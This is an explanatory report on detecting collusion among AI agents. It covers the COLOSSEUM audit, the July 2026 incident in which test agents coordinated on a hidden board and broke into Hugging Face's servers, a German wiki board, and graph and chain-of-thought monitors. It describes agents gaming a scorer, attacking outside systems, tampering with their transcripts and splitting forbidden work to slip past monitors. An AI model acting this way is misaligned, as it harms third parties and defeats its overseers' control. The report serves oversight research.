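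Evidence from inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand against an opponent, Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls rather than folds, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the rare hand that beats hers. Suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call, but an observer who reads the code can tell them apart.

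This works only if the program's variables hold what their names suggest, and a variable labelled as the chance of winning might hold something else. The activations of a language model have no labels, so researchers must first establish what a pattern of numbers represents. A chain of thought is easier to read, but it is still text that the model produced, so an observer needs separate evidence that the reasoning in it led to the action.

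### Auditing messages and actions together

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents write with what they do in three tasks with a known team objective. In the first, agents representing software engineers divide up repair jobs according to their private skills and available hours. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients while an agent called the provisioner distributes supplies. In the third, agents schedule meetings. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before each chooses its actions. A formula gives each agent's reward, and the team's objective is the sum of these rewards.

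Because the formula is known, the auditors can calculate what an agent gave up. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had by changing only its own action, minus the reward it got. Coalition advantage compares the agents suspected of colluding with the others:

coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition

If two colluders could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, and the other four agents could each have gained 3, the coalition advantage is 2. Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for signs of collusion, from 0 to 5, and averaged its answers to three versions of the question.

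In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents had a private channel and no suggestion of how to use it. The comparison runs used the same problems, but all messages were public. In a further condition, the two agents were also told to maximise their own combined reward. The study tested 19 models.

| Change from runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
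|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Random variation alone would put about half the models above zero, so the 11 models in the first row are weak evidence that agents collude without prompting. Nakamura and colleagues found no reliable effect on actions in their own statistical test. The average increase in coalition advantage from the private channel alone, across all models, was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The channel had a clearer effect on the message rating, which rose by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). They also ran 50 pairs of runs instead of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini, which they picked because its first result was high, and found an increase in coalition advantage of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They describe this finding as exploratory.

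The rise in the message rating may not indicate collusion either. Nakamura and colleagues print a private message as an example of unprompted collusion. In it, one agent claims a job that suits its skills, encourages the other to take a different one and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Teammates might write the same in public. On the simplest of the three rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average increase of half a point is weak evidence of collusion. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

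Human raters found the messages hard to classify too. Three people rated 36 transcripts, and the model's ranking of the transcripts correlated with the median human rating at 0.67 on whether collusion had occurred, 0.37 on tampering with other agents' decisions, and 0.42 on persuasion and deception. The raters also agreed less with each other on the last two questions. The model did about as well as a single human rater, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

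### Collusion on paper

When Nakamura and colleagues instructed agents to collude, the messages often contained a plan that the actions did not carry out. They call this "collusion on paper". They describe an agent as giving weight λ to the coalition's aim and 1 − λ to the team's, and distinguish the weight it was told to give the coalition from the weight its behaviour shows. In collusion on paper, the first is above zero and the second is near zero. The auditor uses λ to describe the agents, which don't calculate it themselves.

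A coalition of agents running the model Kimi-K2 might have failed to gain from colluding because other agents had already claimed the good jobs. Nakamura and colleagues therefore let the colluders choose first, but they still gained no significant advantage, even though better choices were available. The researchers attribute this to an inability to coordinate. The record also fits agents that wrote about colluding because their instructions mentioned it and then chose their jobs as usual. As in the example of the reviewer, the two explanations assume different goals and different levels of skill.

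Some failures do look like incompetence. When colluders tried to steer other agents by claiming authority or offering favours, both colluders sometimes chose the job that was best for either of them alone, and clashed. In the worst cases, their regret rose to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion. Other failures were due to a lack of power. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to damage the team's results even if their own results suffered. Those that included the provisioner raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A coalition of Kimi-K2 department agents with the same aim reached only 0.07, which is within the range of ordinary teams.

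Across the 19 models, a larger rise in suspicious messages was not associated with a larger gain for the coalition. The correlation was −0.24 without the instruction to collude and −0.14 with it, and neither differs reliably from zero. With so few models, a moderate link is still possible. The audit also requires knowing in advance which agents might be in the coalition. Its tasks end after one round of actions, so it cannot show whether agents return to a plan later.

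### From a stated plan to intent

A stated plan shows that the sender could formulate it and that the recipients had the chance to read it. It is stronger evidence of intent when agents that pursue such a plan write it down much more often than agents that don't. Instructions to collude weaken this evidence because they make both groups more likely to write the plan down. An observer needs separate tests to tell whether the plan reflects an instruction or the agent's own decision.

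Suppose the coder writes to the reviewer, "Approve this one without running the payment test", and the reviewer does so. The action is stronger evidence than the message alone, but the reviewer may skip the test for everyone. The engineer can check how the reviewer handled changes by other agents. If it always ran the test for them, the engineer can then restart the reviewer several times from the same point with the coder's message removed. If the reviewer now usually runs the test, the message caused it to skip the test.

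Nakamura and colleagues tested such an intervention by having a monitor read the colluders' private channel and post any coordination it found on the public board. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 0.71 to 6.06). The private plans must have affected the agents' actions in at least some of these runs, or exposing them would have made no difference. The posts may have worked by deterring the colluders or by warning the other agents.

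The shop's engineer would still not know why the reviewer complied. It may have wanted the faulty change to go live, or it may simply do what teammates ask. The engineer can rerun the reviewer with the same message but tell it that the change will go live whatever it decides. If it now runs the test and reports the fault, it probably skipped the test before to get the change released. If it still skips the test, it was more likely deferring to the coder.

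## What did the agents' messages show in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, had to infer the agents' aims from the records. They could not rerun most of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn the internal research model behind about 95% of them. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

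### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

On 8 July, one of these agents found that it could leave text for others in a shared software repository. In its first message, it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how the test generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without interacting with its target.

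The agents did not simply submit these answers. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent the following days looking for ways to get past this check, which, as far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI did not make.

Some agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the open internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal internal data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's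 datasets and copied four private code repositories. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### Turning 1.2 million entries into a conversation

OpenAI copied the part of the repository that held the board, which contained about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark a message. With help from an OpenAI researcher, Wijk and colleagues checked that the rest did not look like deliberate communication.

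Nearly nine in ten of the marked entries were file fragments, because an entry could hold only a short text and the agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, with some left unclassified. These totals are approximate, since the published breakdown by category adds up to about 70,000 messages, not counting the files.

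The agents usually opened a message with a word for its purpose, such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER, RESULT or HOLD, so simple search patterns could sort most messages by type. Many messages also named the sender and recipient. No designer required this format, which was close to the typed messages of KQML and FIPA's language. Just over half of the classified messages shared information or ideas, and about a quarter asked for something. Only about 5% coordinated work, for instance by claiming a task or telling others to wait.

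The investigators could tell little from a message's type about why an agent sent it, so they needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each transcript in stretches. From each stretch, it picked out up to five important messages the agent had written and up to ten it had read, and summarised them using the surrounding text. The investigators matched the written messages with the read ones to build a database of about 110,000 messages. This is more than the board held, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 topics.

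The investigators knew the time whenever an agent saw a clock, and they estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times around them. The median error was 12 seconds, though one estimate was off by about nine hours.

In the board's first hours, most messages were about solving the tasks as intended. By 10 July, most were about deceiving the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of messages and files concerned Hugging Face. The classifier could not reliably separate attempts to trick the scorer directly from attempts to alter the records the scorer might read, so the investigators merged the two topics.

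Knowing who had read what also helped to distinguish copied ideas from independent ones. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one too. Its chain of thought described the mailbox as a new convention that would relieve the overcrowded board, so the investigators think it invented the idea separately. Later, another agent looked into somebody else's mailbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention and created its own. An observer who saw only the board might have concluded that one idea had spread to all of them.

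### How complete was the record?

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how many of the board's messages these covered, they took 100 at random and had an AI analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Only a minority had a match. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the messages. It then searched for every agent that had used the board between 7 and 13 July, which produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300.

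Wijk and colleagues ran the test again on the larger collection with a new sample of 100 messages. The analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them. For about six more, it could identify the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it. It could not find the writer of one message. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it contains a small error.)

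Nearly every message in the sample of 100 led back to an agent in the collection, so the investigators concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. Some of that activity was missing from the transcripts, which they estimated contained slightly more than 90% of it. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had erased 3% to 4%, which is consistent with that estimate. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 95% to almost 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second.

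Tracing messages from one board cannot show how much the agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository. Agents also exchanged some data through outside services, including Hugging Face, but the investigators' scans of the transcripts suggest that these channels carried only a small part of the total. The investigators also saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but found no successful attempts.

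### What did "poisoned" mean?

Many messages were hard to understand without reading the agents' reasoning. For example, agents called themselves "poisoned" once the flag for their task had appeared in their transcript by an unintended route. They assumed that the scorer would look for the flag's first appearance, and that a poisoned agent would therefore fail even if it later seemed to succeed legitimately. A reader who saw only the messages might have thought that "poisoned" referred to a damaged program. In at least one message about replacing a stored program, however, "poison" seems to have its ordinary computer security meaning of planting a false copy.

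One agent hesitated over an experiment that would probably end its own chances of passing. Another wrote to it: "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". The message meant that the hesitant agent had already seen its flag and would fail anyway, while the experiment's result could help hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues say only that they believe "oracle" meant the information the experiment would produce. The hesitant agent eventually appeared to agree, reasoning that continuity and fairness favoured going ahead. This is some evidence that agents would give up their own chances for the group, but it is limited because a poisoned agent thought it had little chance of passing anyway.

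Even with the transcripts, the investigators misread an important name. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that they first took "PHASEONE" for a phase in one of the group's projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name, taken from the program that agent had to attack. "PHASEONE" usually referred to one of the board's most active coordinators.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

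To study the motive, Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The analysis agents recorded every reason they found, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or the records of earlier runs | 89 |
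| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of work | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, and they overlap because an agent might want the record of an earlier run either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer worked. When an analysis agent chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

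The course of events is better evidence that the agents cared more about the scorer than about stealing answers. Any agent on the board could already produce its flag, and the agents attacked anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' test of intent, they did not attack to get the flags. They could still have wanted a worked solution that used the specified weakness, because it would have passed the check they expected. But many had already concluded that their tasks had no such solution.

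The leading coordinator's behaviour also fits this explanation. It hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym target programs, and it sent other agents to look for one. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

An observer who knew how OpenAI really scored the test, and saw only that the agents were taking private datasets, would probably have inferred that they wanted answers. OpenAI's staff described the motive this way three weeks before the investigators published. In *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Eastland quotes Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the agents thought of attacking outside systems to find the answers to their test. The messages and chains of thought showed what this explanation left out, which was the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

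### Who directed the work?

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the agent that founded the board and a much larger budget for running. The founder gave its notes to the second agent, which became the leading coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those posted while it was active. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that 9 of the agents had received work that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

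An assignment shows what the coordinator wanted other agents to do, but not whether it affected their behaviour. One project provides some evidence that it did. On 9 July, several agents tried to learn how the scorer worked by arranging for information to reach the board after their own runs ended. The project then mostly stopped. The experiments resumed after the coordinator put particular agents in charge and told them to recruit others that had little budget left. Most failed, but on 11 July a recruit, with technical help from several other agents, obtained the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

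The attack on Hugging Face depended less on this coordinator. The founder had first asked whether anyone had passwords for the site. Once the attack was under way, other agents divided up the work, including one called JAN183411, which had first run commands on the servers. But only a quarter of the 100 agents in the table cited an assignment or a division of work. About 20% of active agents were taking part before an agent confirmed the first way into the servers, and that share rose rapidly afterwards. Many agents seem to have joined without an order because they read about a breakthrough.

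Activity fell sharply when JAN183411 and other coordinators stopped on 12 July. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, so the fall does not show how much the group depended on the coordinators.

### Did the agents know that the attack was out of bounds?

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness. On their first visit, the investigators had an analysis agent examine between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood this limit. Agents often wrote that their own actions or those of others were unintended, and the investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages are good evidence about the agents that wrote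 them but weaker evidence about all 700, because the sample was small and came from transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion.

A few agents set limits on what they would do. One decided to avoid the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued to use stolen passwords but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the plan because it would involve manipulating a person, and the third agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the plan had found the Hugging Face passwords and the first way into the servers, so it applied some limits of its own even though it broke the limits of its task.

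No agent reported the attack to a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered raising an alarm. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

Some agents may have taken assignments from the board without thinking they were disobeying OpenAI. OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and testing. One OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that this training could explain why the agents treated requests from the board as instructions.

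The case does not perfectly fit the definition of collusion either. The agents cooperated toward a goal that OpenAI had not approved, but they posted their plans in more or less readable English on OpenAI's own server. They often reasoned about evading automated checks, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about escaping detection by people. The investigators note that their scans could have missed stronger cases.

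### Which records could the investigators trust?

Agents altered the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler cases, and their first search for deception missed the practice altogether. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though this figure depends on where one draws the line between clear interest and a passing thought.

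The investigators found no sign that agents disguised their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could also have read it. One agent's reasoning included the question of whether that reasoning was recorded at all. Actions were the better evidence in Pramod and colleagues' tests, but in this attack agents had tampered with part of the record of their actions, and their reasoning helped to expose the tampering. A model that expected someone to read its reasoning might write less openly.

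### An analyst that had taken part

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so three people could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

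The analysis agents searched the full collection for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as joining the attack, deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each kind, the model read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then reviewed the highest-rated passages and a random selection, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them.

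The estimate of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches and has no accompanying recall or false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues found errors and poor judgment in the analysis agents' work, some of which they did not notice for some time. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the first analysis agent's account, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators thought both analysis agents had understated the deception, though they had no evidence that either did so deliberately.

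They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted, and reading about that activity might have prompted it to do so again. Running the same searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check. The figures for motives and for who received whose assignments depend heavily on the analyst, although the text of the messages and the damage at Hugging Face do not.

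### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the period and the questions for the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from that week. The agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behaviour.

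Critics objected that this left out the events most likely to explain the attack. They also argued that an investigation is not independent if the company can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. OpenAI had, for example, limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. The investigators had to paraphrase any other passages they used, and they marked their guesses where they did not understand one.

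Wijk and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They say they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say the report notes every other removal by OpenAI that was important to those conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them the larger set of transcripts after they pointed out what was missing, which improved the evidence considerably.

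### Two months of messages

OpenAI's report describes an earlier board that the agents used before the July one. It began during training in May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the repository in case another agent had it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another and formed the first board | No reported alarm |
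| About 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the board | An internal team saw an agent use the board and saw forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the repository | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using a message board |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the repository | Responders discovered the break-in and took the repository offline |
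| 8–13 July | Built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | No reported alarm about the attack |
| 19–20 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it with Hugging Face |

Eastland, writing about an OpenAI presentation on 5 August, called the boards "undetected". OpenAI's later report shows that this was only partly true. Some staff saw signs of the first board in May. Those who handled the June alarm knew about it but decided that the test could continue. After the July outage, the incident-response leaders still did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI fixed the repository's known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July.

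The agents had a new board within about a day. OpenAI says the agents running on its research model had been trained while the first board existed, which may explain why they looked for another. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords during an internal investigation. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that the company had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July.

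OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have caught the agents. According to CyberScoop, it ran its automatic review system on a set of transcripts from the incident and reported that the system would have flagged them. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking other companies. But OpenAI chose the transcripts knowing that they came from the incident, and the result does not include a false-alarm rate. Staff would also have had to act on the alarm, which they did not do in June. The company now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if they do not resolve the problem. Automated readers have also been tested more broadly on harmful coordination.

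### The board on a German wiki

While the first board grew inside OpenAI, agents filled another on DseWiki, a public German site for programmers that is about 25 years old. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the site had received only about ten edits in the previous 20 years. The agents' activity began on 11 May and stopped on 22 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports close to 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, though one agent may have used several names.

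Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, discovered the posts in late August while searching public websites for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They had only the posts and public server logs, not transcripts or chains of thought. The posts showed agents sharing advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and answers to timed web-search tests. When the site's administrator began to delete their pages, one agent warned the others and named a backup page. At the peak, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

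The researchers also had to work out whose agents these were. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose a username, and some of the agents even impersonated the site's administrator. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees visited the site after the activity. None of these clues was conclusive, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged the agents as its own.

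OpenAI says that the wiki activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. It also rejects the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, that the agents' behaviour amounted to hacking. According to NDTV, the agents were supposed to have read-only access to websites. The posts show that they got around this restriction, but an agent could have posted without recognising that it was breaking a rule. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could look for that recognition in the chain of thought.

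## How well do automated readers detect harmful coordination from text?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face posted tens of thousands of messages in under a week, more than OpenAI's staff could have read as they arrived. To catch a plan like theirs in time, an operator needs a program to read the messages. Most of these programs are language models instructed to look for signs of harm. They differ mainly in whether they judge single messages, whole conversations or the pattern of contacts across a team.

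### One plot in four messages

Suppose that the online shop's coder and reviewer both want a faulty change to go live, and that the payment test would stop it. Over an afternoon, they post four messages to the team:

1. The coder reports that the payment test is running slowly.
2. The reviewer has noticed this too, and adds that the test failed last week on an unrelated change.
3. The coder suggests making the test optional until someone has time to repair it.
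4. The reviewer agrees and approves the coder's change.

A monitor that scores each message separately will probably pass all four, because honest engineers write similar messages every day. Such a monitor is inexpensive to run and can block an openly harmful message before anyone receives it, but it cannot combine small signs from several messages. Agents have exploited this weakness in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an agent at OpenAI that divided forbidden work into smaller steps so that none looked clearly wrong. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

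A monitor that reads the whole conversation can notice that the test became optional just before the change it would have stopped. But an honest team with an unreliable test could have written the same four messages. To tell the two teams apart, the monitor needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the log of last week's test runs. Some transcripts from the July attack were also so long that the investigators' model had to read them in sections, which again separates parts of a plot that are far apart.

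Automated readers given the whole conversation have had limited success in tests. The one tested on Mohsin and Rahman's committees missed three quarters of the collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though some plots never appeared in the public messages it read. The test was also demanding because some harmless groups resembled colluding ones, for example by coordinating honestly in private. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents could recognise willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, and that readers given the full conversation missed many of these exchanges.

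### Agents as nodes, messages as edges

A graph detector analyzes who communicates with whom. Each agent is a node in the graph, and each message is an edge connecting two nodes. Some detectors also label each node with a summary of what its agent wrote, or label edges with terms such as "agrees".

*Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* gives an example of a pattern that appears only in the links between agents. In its simulation, models had an incentive to get sabotaged code past review, and six of the seven models submitted such code in 35% to 76% of attempts. Models from three developers also sent 29% to 39% of their review requests, each harmless in itself, to other saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

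Establishing a preference of this size takes many messages. If an agent chose at random, four or more of its first ten requests would go to saboteurs about 12% of the time. Over 100 requests, 29 or more would go to saboteurs only about 2% of the time. The simulation's designers knew who the saboteurs were, but an operator would have to search every possible group, and some groups will look unusually close by chance. An agent may also prefer a reviewer for a harmless reason, such as quick replies.

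### Looking for the agent that differs from the rest

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, built a detector that needs no examples of attacks. A small language model first turns each agent's latest response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector combines this list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole system, which gives a vector z for each agent. Its anomaly score for agent i, in a system of N agents, is

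s(i) = −(1/N) Σ_j sim(z_i, z_j)

where sim measures how closely two vectors agree. The agent that least resembles the others gets the highest score. For training, Miao and colleagues took records of normal teams, added random noise to the numbers for some agents, and taught the detector to separate the altered agents from the rest.

They then compromised three agents in each simulated system by planting false instructions in their input, corrupting their memories or misusing their tools. BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across the attacks and four network shapes. G-Safeguard, an earlier graph detector that learns from labelled attackers, scored 0.94 to 1.00. This lead depended on training G-Safeguard on the same kind of attack it was tested on. When Miao and colleagues trained it on planted instructions and tested it on corrupted memories, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64,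 below BlindGuard's 0.73 to 0.79.

A detector of this kind is poorly suited to detecting the shop's plot. The coder's and reviewer's messages are about ordinary engineering and resemble each other, so in a team of three, the lead would be the odd one out and might get the highest score. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) identifies a related weakness in graph detectors. Averaging an agent's features with those of its neighbours can blur the signs that it is malicious, so the paper's own detector keeps a separate copy of each agent's features.

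Another remedy is to put more evidence into the graph. *PropGuard* (2026) gives each agent a new node in every round, so the graph also records the order of events. The paper describes agents' responses alone as a weak basis for tracing harmful influence to its source, so a fuller version of each node holds the messages the agent received, its memory and its tool results. In the shop's plot, such a node could include the test log that contradicts the reviewer.

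### A graph detector built for collusion

In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on agents that work together to mislead a team. The paper defines three kinds of attack. In a false consensus, the attackers endorse each other and question anyone who disagrees. In targeted suppression, they repeatedly cast doubt on one agent. In group exclusion, they reject whatever outsiders say.

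GroupGuard begins with a language model that labels each message as support, a question or information. From these labels, it builds a graph and looks for groups of agents that mostly support one another. For a candidate group C, it calculates

loyalty = (total weight of support messages within C) / (|C| × (|C| − 1))

where |C| is the number of agents in the group. For a false consensus, the suspicion score is α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression. Aggression is the average intensity of the group's questioning of outsiders who disagree, and α sets the balance between the two. In the shop's plot, the reviewer supported the coder twice and the coder never explicitly supported the reviewer. If every message has a weight of 1, the pair's loyalty is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. Their aggression is zero, because the lead never objected. A helpful reviewer and a competent coder would produce the same graph.

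GroupGuard therefore tests suspected agents with multiple-choice problems whose answers range from benign to malicious. Tao and colleagues chose the problems that best separated attackers from honest agents in a simulation where they knew which agents were attackers. If an agent's answers confirm the suspicion, GroupGuard cuts that agent's outgoing links.

In the main experiment, five agents, two of them attackers, had up to three rounds to solve problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Tao and colleagues compared GroupGuard with G-Safeguard and AutoDefense, a system of language models that analyses the text of responses. The table shows their results averaged over three models and five sets of problems.

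| Detection accuracy | False consensus | Targeted suppression | Group exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense (text) | 66% | 64% | 75% |
| G-Safeguard (trained graph detector) | 79% | 76% | 81% |
| GroupGuard (graph and questions) | 79% | 78% | 83% |

If accuracy means the share of agents judged correctly, a detector that labeled every agent honest would score 60%, because three of the five agents were honest. By that standard, the text reader detected very little. GroupGuard's lead of about one point over G-Safeguard is too small to matter. All 45 of GroupGuard's separate results are whole percentages and most of the other detectors' results are not, so Tao and colleagues may have scored the three detectors differently.

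The graph also contributed less than the table suggests. Against a false consensus, GroupGuard was only 63% accurate without its questions, about the same as the text reader, and 83% accurate with them. Most of the gain therefore came from intervening with questions. The attackers also had no private channel and followed the patterns that the graph was built to find, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might imitate honest interaction. Because 40% of the agents were attackers, the figures do not show how many false alarms to expect where collusion is rare.

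### Chain of thought as a second text

The coder's reasoning could clarify what its messages leave unclear. It might contain the sentence "my change will fail the payment test, so I should get the test made optional", or it might describe a real fault in the test. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor models' reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. They also warned that this opportunity may be easily lost, because how developers build a model can make its reasoning less informative.

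A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 test in which Anthropic's researchers gave models questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that this measure can be too harsh, because a hint may shape the written steps without being named.

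A monitor can also miss more violations when it reads more text. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. According to Exame, it missed 19% of them when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The cause and the number of records compared are unknown. Perhaps the reasoning contained a plausible excuse for the action, and a closely related model was inclined to accept it. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to read the full reasoning, which prevented a check with another developer's model.

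Records of actions are not always the better evidence, as the tampering in the July attack showed. An operator could use one monitor that reads only actions and another that also reads the reasoning, and respond to an alarm from either. In the institute's simulation, this combination would have missed at most 19% of violations, but it would have produced both monitors' false alarms.

### What do the laboratories read?

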